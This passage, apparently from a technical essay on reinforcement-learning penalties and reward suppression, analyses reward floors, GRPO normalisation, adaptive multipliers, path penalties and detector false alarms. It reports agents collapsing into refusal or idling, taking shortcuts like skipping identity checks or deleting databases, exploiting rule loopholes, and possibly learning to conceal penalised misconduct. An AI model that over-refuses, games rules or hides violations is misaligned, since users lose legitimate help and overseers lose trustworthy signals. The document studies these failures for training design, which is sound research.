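| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG with documents | 53% | 48.8% → 56.6% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG without documents | 47% | 40.1% → 38.7% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NQ | 41% | 38.7% → 34.9% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CRAG without documents | 39% | 30.6% → 24.9% | 66% |
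| Qwen2.5-7B, NQ | 34% | 23.0% → 11.9% | 83% |

Where answering earned reward, the models gave more correct responses after training. Where answering lost reward, they gave fewer, and the drop was larger when starting accuracy was lower. Some of this drop is rational, because a model should give up lucky guesses on questions it usually gets wrong. But losing half of its correct responses, as Qwen did on NQ, looks more like a partial collapse.

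Gao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a batch size of 64, quickly reached 100% abstention and stopped learning. The model could abstain in ordinary words, so the collapse doesn't depend on a special symbol. They attribute it to groups of responses that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, which dominated early training. In such a group, abstaining always gets a positive advantage, even if the model could have found the right answer with more practice.

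The model did not collapse into abstention when it was first trained on a mixture in which half the questions gave no credit for abstaining. When no question in the first stage gave such credit, the model stopped abstaining, and later rewards for doing so had no effect because it never sampled an abstention.

Models can become over-cautious in other ways. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that when abstaining on answerable questions was not penalized, false refusals rose substantially and accuracy on those questions fell sharply. In *RLNVR* (2025), several overlapping penalties outweighed the rewards, and the model fell back on repeating its prompt and other familiar text. *RLVP* (2026) found zero success in every run that used penalties without a reward for completing the task. But *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate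 rewards for abstaining could reduce wrong answers without severe losses, especially in larger models.

### How little it takes to favour idling

An agent can collapse into doing nothing even without a penalty. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When refusing also earned 0, the agent refused 1.7% of questions and answered 49.3% correctly. When refusing earned 0.05, it refused 99.9% and answered none correctly.

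A rational agent would accept a reward of 0.05 for refusing only if its chance of answering correctly were below 5%. Group normalisation probably explains why agents learned to refuse more often than this. Before an agent has learned to search well, many groups contain no correct answer, and a single refusal among seven wrong answers gets an advantage of 2.65 whether it earns 0.05 or 1. Agents first trained on 5,000 examples from a stronger model did not collapse into refusing, even when refusing earned 0.8.

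Under reward suppression, an agent gets the same reward for acting as for idling, so any remaining penalty on acting makes idling the better option. This might be a separate penalty on energy use or response length that the designer didn't suppress. Schulz's yoked language models, for example, learned to avoid a small deduction.

Suppose an agent can act or idle, and each action costs 0.05. While reward is suppressed, acting earns −0.05 and idling earns 0. With a reward floor of 0.1, acting earns 0.05 and idling earns 0.1. Idling is better by 0.05 in both cases, so the floor doesn't stop the agent from learning to idle.

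With the plain policy gradient and a learning rate of 0.1, the probability of acting falls slowly. A window of 15 steps lowers it from 0.900 to about 0.899, and one step of normal reward more than reverses this drop on average. The probability would take about 12,000 steps to fall below 1%. GRPO is much more sensitive because it magnifies the small penalty. With groups of eight, the same 15 steps lower the probability to about 0.80, and recovery takes about 15 normal steps.

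Outside the suppression window, the threat of suppression is less likely than the threat of a negative reward to teach an agent to do nothing. A large negative reward can make acting worse than doing nothing. Suppression only withholds reward, so an agent can't increase its total by giving up if acting itself incurs no negative reward and doing nothing earns zero.

That protection can fail when each action reduces reward and suppression windows are frequent. An agent that breaks the rule at every opportunity might earn 1 in one round and nothing in the next 15. If each action subtracts 0.1, its total over the 16 rounds is −0.6, and it would score higher by idling. A floor of 0.1 in the suppressed rounds would raise the total to 0.9, but it would also reward the agent for having broken the rule.

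## Choosing and running a penalty that keeps the agent learning

An agent can learn from a penalty only if its actions change how much reward it loses. The simplest way to do this is to leave the task reward on and subtract a fixed amount for each violation. A designer who still wants to suspend reward, perhaps because the rules of a simulated society include it, can pause policy updates during the suspension. Neither approach needs a reward floor.

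### Seven penalties compared

Suppose an agent can work, idle or break a rule. Working earns 1, idling earns 0 and breaking the rule earns 1.5, so without a penalty the agent gradually learns to break the rule. At the start, the agent works in 80% of rounds, idles in 10% and breaks the rule in 10%. The table shows each penalty applied for 15 rounds, each a separate episode. The last column uses the average REINFORCE update with a learning rate of 0.1.

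| Penalty | Work | Idle | Violate | Work minus violate | Chance of violating after 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 10.5% |
| Zero reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.0% |
| Constant floor | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10.0% |
| Floor for compliant acts only | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 9.8% |
| Reward multiplied by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 10.0% |
| Subtract 1 for each violation | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8.4% |
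| Subtract an adjustable λ | 1 | 0 | 1.5 − λ | λ − 0.5 | depends on λ |
| Skip the updates | unused | unused | unused | none | 10.0% |

If the rounds belong to one episode, a suspension also lowers the return of the violation that triggered it, an effect the table does not include.

Subtracting 1 works best of the fixed penalties because it makes breaking the rule worse than working and still rewards working over idling. The deduction has to exceed the 0.5 that the agent gains by breaking the rule, so one of 0.3 would only slow its drift towards violations.

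Multiplying every reward by 0.1 preserves the order of the rewards, so if breaking the rule yielded the most reward before, it still does. Scaling can discourage violations only if the factor depends on the violation, as it did for the four-legged robot.

The smallest change that would make Liu's floor informative is to give it only for compliant acts. The agent would then learn to comply but not to do the task, because idling and working would bring the same reward. The designer could fix this by giving 0.2 for compliant work and 0.1 for compliant idling.

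GRPO would learn from the compliant-only floor much faster than REINFORCE does, because GRPO's updates don't depend on the scale of rewards, as *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) notes.

Neither zero reward nor skipped updates give the agent any information during the suspension, but skipping updates avoids the drift. The designer should also pause the optimiser, so that momentum and weight decay don't keep moving the policy. The agent still needs an update for the violation that triggered the suspension, with the lost rewards included in that violation's return, because otherwise it learns nothing from the penalty.

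Another option is to create differences in reward when a group of attempts would otherwise all receive the same one. *JURY-RL* (2026) describes a way to train models without an answer key, in which a verifier checks the most common answer in each group. When the check is inconclusive, giving every attempt zero would stall learning and waste the computation. The method instead gives a negative reward to attempts with the most common answer and distributes rewards among the others so that the group's total is zero. This helps only if the less common answers are more likely to be right than the unconfirmed one.

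### Penalties that adjust themselves

With a fixed deduction, the designer has to guess the right size. *SafeDojo* (2026), which applies GRPO to robots controlled by vision-language models, points out that the balance between reward and safety is sensitive to this choice. Lagrangian methods adjust the deduction during training. The designer chooses an acceptable violation rate d, and the algorithm updates the deduction λ, called the multiplier:

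λ ← max(0, λ + η(violation rate − d))

Here η is a step size. In the example, the agent breaks the rule in 10% of rounds. With d at 1% and η at 0.5, λ rises by about 0.045 per update. It passes 0.5 after about 12 updates, and breaking the rule then no longer gives the agent a net gain. λ keeps rising until the violation rate reaches 1%, and falls if the rate drops further. The agent receives the task reward throughout.

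*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) explains that GRPO complicates this method. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, and one success and one failure break a rule. If the algorithm subtracts λ for each violation and then normalises the combined score, it divides the reward and the penalty by the same standard deviation. The table shows how much weight each has after normalisation.

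| Multiplier | Weight on success | Weight on violations |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| λ = 3 | 0.36 | 0.93 |

If the algorithm combines the task and violation parts before normalising, tripling λ raises the weight on violations by less than half and cuts the weight on the task by more than half. If it normalises the parts separately and then combines them, tripling λ triples the weight on violations and leaves the task's weight unchanged. Girgis and colleagues normalise the parts separately but make the weights sum to 1, so raising one weight lowers the others.

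Their driving experiment closely resembles reward suppression. They trained a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to plan a car's path. The benchmark's score for a scene is zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives in the wrong direction or runs a red light. Otherwise, the score depends on progress, comfort and similar measures.

| Training | Score on real scenes | Score on synthetic scenes |
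|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO, zero reward after any violation | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| GRPO, adaptive multipliers | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO, zero reward after any violation | 0.589 | 0.415 |
| PPO, adaptive multipliers | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Zeroing the reward after a rule violation lowered the same score that training used as the reward. With GRPO, the car made more progress along its route but caused more collisions. Girgis and colleagues attribute the poor result to lost information, since a plan that breaks one rule scores the same as one that breaks three.

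Unlike a suppression window, the experiment removed only an attempt's own reward, and only for that attempt's own violation. Much of the contrast therefore remained, and a window would remove more of it. The published table doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

### A separate channel for violations

In *RLVP*, Bojie Li and Noah Shi developed a similar penalty for language-model agents that act in the real world. A phone agent might resolve a billing dispute by calling outside business hours or skipping an identity check. A reward for the outcome alone can't discourage such shortcuts, because they often make success more likely. Li works at Pine AI, which makes an assistant for such phone calls, but the experiments used simulated tasks and benchmarks.

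A fixed program checks each action against the rules. A violation subtracts λ from the score of the tokens that produced the action. Meeting an obligation, such as reading a file before overwriting it, adds β. The algorithm normalises these path scores separately from the outcome reward before combining the two, so that rare violations still count.

Li and Shi explain the benefit through the variance of the rewards in a group:

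Var(R) = Var(O) + β²Var(Φ) + 2βCov(O, Φ)

O is the outcome reward, Φ is the path score and β is the path score's weight. When every attempt fails, the first and last terms are zero, but the path scores can still differ. If one of four failed attempts deletes a database and gets a path score of −1 while the others get 0, its advantage is −1.73 and the others' is +0.58. The agent therefore learns not to delete the database even before it can do the task.

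They tested this on TerminalBench, where an agent types commands into a real computer environment. The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs with a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Measure | Outcome reward and path penalty | Outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 ± 0.63 | 3.71 ± 0.52 |
| Task success | 0.097 ± 0.060 | 0.122 ± 0.076 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

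The penalty cut violations by more than 80% without making the agent passive. However, both agents failed about 90% of tasks, so the result doesn't show that a capable agent would give up harmful shortcuts that work. In simpler simulated tasks, violation-free episodes rose from almost none to nearly all, while the success rate stayed high.

Li and Shi draw four design rules from their experiments:

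1. Penalise specific bad actions that a program can check, and never a lack of progress. An agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps at all.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act. In a separate theorem-proving test, a 30-billion-parameter model received a penalty for failed proof steps and no other reward. Success fell to zero in all three runs, while three signals without a penalty kept the model working in every run.
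3. Pair the penalty with a credit for the compliant action. Agents trained without the credit learned to comply more slowly and less reliably.
4. Make sure that the agent sometimes produces the compliant behaviour and can't fake it. In one task, an agent had to read an access list and request permission before editing a file. No agent discovered this, so every method that relied on reward alone scored zero. After a single demonstration, the agent succeeded on all new instances.

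The full recipe includes a few demonstrations at the start and gradually removes the path scores once the agent complies.

Following some of these rules doesn't guarantee success. In the theorem-proving test, adding a credit to the penalty rescued only one run in three. Keeping an outcome reward isn't always enough either, since the question-answering models that collapsed into refusal earned rewards for correct answers.

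In an airline customer-service benchmark, generic rules, such as confirming before each risky action, led the agent to avoid those actions and stop being useful. Rules based on the airline's own policies avoided this problem, but on average they never did better than training on the outcome alone. A program could check whether a booking change was allowed, but not whether the customer wanted it.

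### When the task itself gives no reward

An agent may also earn zero because its task is too hard. A constant reward floor doesn't help there either, because the agent still has no attempt that scores better than the others.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a puzzle that it never solved. The model had to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint, with ten branches of ten nodes each. They trained it with four methods:

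- Dr. GRPO, which rewards only correct final answers.
- VinePPO, which scores each reasoning step by how much it changes the model's chance of success.
- Progress rewards, which also score each step but use another model's chance of success.
- Best-of-N training, which encourages varied answers so that at least one might be right.

All four methods stayed at zero. VinePPO could not distinguish better steps from worse ones because no continuation of any step succeeded. For the progress rewards, Prakash and Buvanesh also tried helper models that solved 65% and 85% of the puzzles. These helpers gave 50% to 60% of steps a nonzero score, but the trained model often ended up repeating characters or words.

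Mixing easier puzzles into the training set solved the problem without any change to the algorithm. When half the training puzzles had five branches of five nodes, the model trained with plain Dr. GRPO learned the hard ones as well. Puzzles with only two branches did not help, because the model learned to check two branches and stop. Puzzles with two-node branches also failed, because the model could solve them with a simple lookup. A mixture of all these sizes worked, so the designer didn't have to identify the right difficulty in advance. The evidence comes from one small model and one kind of puzzle.

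Cai and colleagues show why a small increase in success rate matters so much when a model rarely solves a task. At low success rates, the chance that a group of attempts is useful, meaning it contains both successes and failures, is roughly the group size times the success rate. With eight attempts per group, raising the success rate from 0.1% to 1% raises the share of useful groups from 0.8% to 7.7%.

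Newer methods try to produce those first successes directly. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (Ding, 2026) briefly trains a small add-on to the model on correct solutions to the problems where every attempt failed. The model then retries those problems with the add-on, and successful attempts replace failed ones in the training batch. This gave a usable signal to about 43% of the groups of attempts that had all failed. Across 16 combinations of benchmark and number of attempts, performance rose by 3.8 percentage points on average. The method requires known solutions, and the comparison uses each run's best checkpoints.

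*SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) compares ways to handle groups with equal scores, using a model that started at 33.9% accuracy. A "virtual reward" sped up early learning and raised accuracy to 47.2% by update 80, but accuracy then fell to 44.4% by update 200, and responses grew to 2.3 times the length of those from ordinary training. Sampling fewer easy problems gave the best final accuracy, 48.9%. In this comparison, the gains from making better use of real reward differences lasted longer than those from the artificial signal, though these results are for one model.

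Partial credit also helps only when attempts earn different amounts of it. In a software-repair experiment by Li and Shi, none of the 156 attempts passed any hidden tests, so rewarding the share of tests passed would also have given every attempt the same score. In a related experiment, path scores changed the agent's behaviour, but it still fixed almost no bugs. Productive actions rose from about 1.5 per episode to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another, partly because the path scores rewarded them. Penalised habits, such as repeating a failed command, became less common.

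*When Every Rollout Fails* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, identifies exploration as the central problem when no attempt succeeds. Better exploration would not be enough during a suppression window, because a successful attempt would receive the same reward as a failed one.

### False alarms

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of rounds, and a detector catches 90% of violations but also flags 5% of innocent rounds. In 10,000 checked rounds, it flags 90 of the 100 violations and 495 of the 9,900 innocent rounds. About 85% of suppression windows therefore follow an innocent round.

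With 15-round windows, this agent would spend about 47% of its time without reward, compared with 12% if there were no false alarms. The average update still discourages violations, because they trigger a window far more often than compliance does. But with a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that otherwise complies loses an average of about 7.0 in reward per violation, compared with about 12.5 if there were no false alarms, because a false alarm would often have taken that reward away anyway.

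The detector could flag no more than 0.9% of innocent rounds if at least half of the windows are to follow a real violation. The designer could also require a second detector to agree. If the second detector were as accurate as the first and their errors were independent, only 23% of windows would follow an innocent round, and the pair would still catch 81% of violations. The second detector would help much less if it made the same mistakes as the first.

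False alarms do less damage when the penalty is a single deduction. With a deduction of 1, the agent loses 0.9 on average when it violates and 0.05 when it complies, which preserves most of the intended difference between the two. The agent also keeps its task reward in every round.

Li and Shi found that a language model made a poor detector for training. In a simulated customer-service task, training with a fixed rule checker left 0.38 violations per episode. When the model judged its own actions instead, 0.94 remained and no run completed the task, even though the judge caught every violation and only about 6% of its flags were wrong.

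Freezing the judge made no difference, so they blame the false flags. That explanation is plausible, but they didn't vary the rate of false flags to test it. The rule checker's results were also uneven. Its success rate over three runs was 0.33 ± 0.47, which is what one complete success and two complete failures would produce.

More accurate detection doesn't remove every risk, because penalising detected misconduct can teach an agent to conceal it.

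### Length, exit and the critic

A window only needs to be long enough to make violations unprofitable. The figures here assume that the agent normally complies, that the lost rewards count towards the violation's return, that the discount factor is 0.99, and that 90% of violations are detected with no false alarms. With a one-round window, a violator loses 0.89 on average, which exceeds the gain of 0.5 in the example. A fifteen-round window would outweigh a gain of up to 12.5. A longer window deters violations more strongly, but it also adds rounds in which the agent can't learn its task.

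Closing the suppression window after five compliant rounds in a row, instead of after a fixed time, can restore some of the difference in return between complying and violating inside the window. A violation in the last suppressed round then restarts the count and lowers the agent's return by about 4.9, even though every reward inside the window is zero. The count should include only rounds in which the agent also works, because otherwise the agent could leave the window by idling.

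False alarms lengthen such windows. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of compliant rounds, an agent that always complies needs about 5.8 rounds on average to get five unflagged rounds in a row, and about 23 to get 15.

Exceptions to a rule create loopholes. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) studies agents that follow the letter of a rule but defeat its purpose. In one example, a version of Pac-Man, the player must not eat ghosts except in self-defence next to an orange one. Eating ghosts earns points, so the agent has a reason to seek out orange ghosts. Liu's grace period creates a similar loophole, because no new penalty can start for 20 rounds. A deduction for each violation during this period would close it.

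Alcaraz ranks the agent's goals instead of adding them up. The agent first minimises violations, then avoids benefiting from exceptions it caused, and only then maximises reward. This ranking works for agents that learn a separate value for each goal. A standard policy gradient combines the goals into one advantage, so it would need large deductions or constraints to approximate the ranking.

If the designer skips policy updates inside the window, the critic can keep training on the unsuppressed reward, which avoids the rebound when the window closes. If updates continue, the critic needs either the window flag and round counter described earlier or a count of the compliant rounds the agent still needs. The designer should normalise advantages separately inside and outside the window.

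When the algorithm replaces later rewards with the critic's predictions, the critic must also predict the lost reward. The two-output critic described earlier can do this.

### What to log

Verma recommends tracking entropy, the mean and spread of rewards, the KL divergence from a reference policy, the gradient norm and the rate of badly formatted outputs. In Verma's experience, most failing runs show trouble in these measures 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks down. A 15-update window would end before such a trend became clear, so designers should compare each measure just before, during and after a window.

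| Measure | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Spread of rewards within a group or situation | Zero means that the task reward is teaching nothing |
| Entropy | A fall suggests that the agent is committing to a few actions, and a rise suggests drift towards random choice |
| KL divergence from a copy saved when the window opened | Any steady increase during a flat reward is drift |
| Rate of acting, and rate of finishing tasks | A fall in both suggests inaction, while a fall in finished tasks alone suggests busywork |
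| Gradient norm | A spike when the window closes suggests a critic or optimiser problem |
| Recovery time | Rounds until task success returns to its level before the window |

Verma suggests, as starting points, stepping in when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps or the KL divergence passes 0.5. These numbers come from one practitioner's small-scale training runs. The KL limit would be far too loose for the two-action agent, whose probability of choosing A could fall from 0.9 to 0.5 before the divergence passed the limit. A better limit would be based on the ordinary variation between copies saved 15 updates apart.

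Two of these measures can mislead. Under a floor, the gradient norm can stay above zero even when the agent is learning nothing. Recovery time depends on how precise the test is. Verma calculates that, at 50% accuracy, the margin of error is 16 percentage points for a test of 36 questions and 4.4 points for one of 500. On the smaller test, an agent could appear to recover or relapse by chance.

### A test that would isolate the floor

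To find out whether paying 0.1 helps, a researcher would need to compare runs that differ in nothing else. The work by Ding offers a useful model. Its baseline used the same data, settings, hardware and number of steps as the new method, and both used the same five random seeds. A suitable experiment on the floor could have these arms:

| Arm | Reward inside the window | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No window | Normal | Shows how the agent changes anyway |
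| Zero | 0 | The comparison for the floor |
| Floor | 0.1 | Liu's proposal |
| Higher floor | 0.5 | Shows whether a larger payment has a larger effect |
| Skipped updates | 0, with the policy frozen | Shows how much of the harm comes from drift |
| Shifted baseline | 0, with the baseline lowered by 0.1 | Separates the reward from the advantage |

In the first stage, every arm except the one without a window should start from the same saved agent and open its windows at the same rounds, whatever the agent does. If violations opened the windows, the arms would soon have different numbers of windows, which would be hard to separate from the effect of the floor. A second stage could let violations open the windows to test whether the agent learns to avoid violations. Both stages should run once with each round as its own episode and once with all rounds in one episode.

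After the windows, the researcher would measure violations, task success, recovery time and how fast the agent learns a new task. The new task matters because Liu claims the floor prevents learned helplessness, and an agent can drift without becoming helpless. To test that claim fully, the experiment would also need yoked pairs of agents, like those in Schulz's study.

A handful of runs would be too few to detect a small effect. With five matched pairs, the 95% interval extends 1.24 standard deviations of the paired differences on either side of the average, compared with 0.47 for 20 pairs. In one of Li and Shi's pilot runs, learning was 2.4 times as fast, but the effect reversed when they ran the same configuration again.

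For an agent with a fixed baseline of 0.9, the floor should reduce random drift by about a ninth. Detecting that reduction with 80% probability would take roughly 570 unmatched runs per arm, which is easy for the two-action agent but unrealistic for a large language model. Liu's argument implies a much larger difference, which a smaller experiment could confirm or rule out.

The shifted-baseline arm could identify the mechanism with less effort. When each round is its own episode and the baseline is 0.9, a reward of 0.1 gives an advantage of −0.8, the same as a reward of zero with a baseline of 0.8. If both arms also use the same random draws and critic training, their policies should match at every update. Any benefit of the floor would then come from a slightly less negative advantage, which the designer could also produce by lowering the baseline and keeping the reward at zero.
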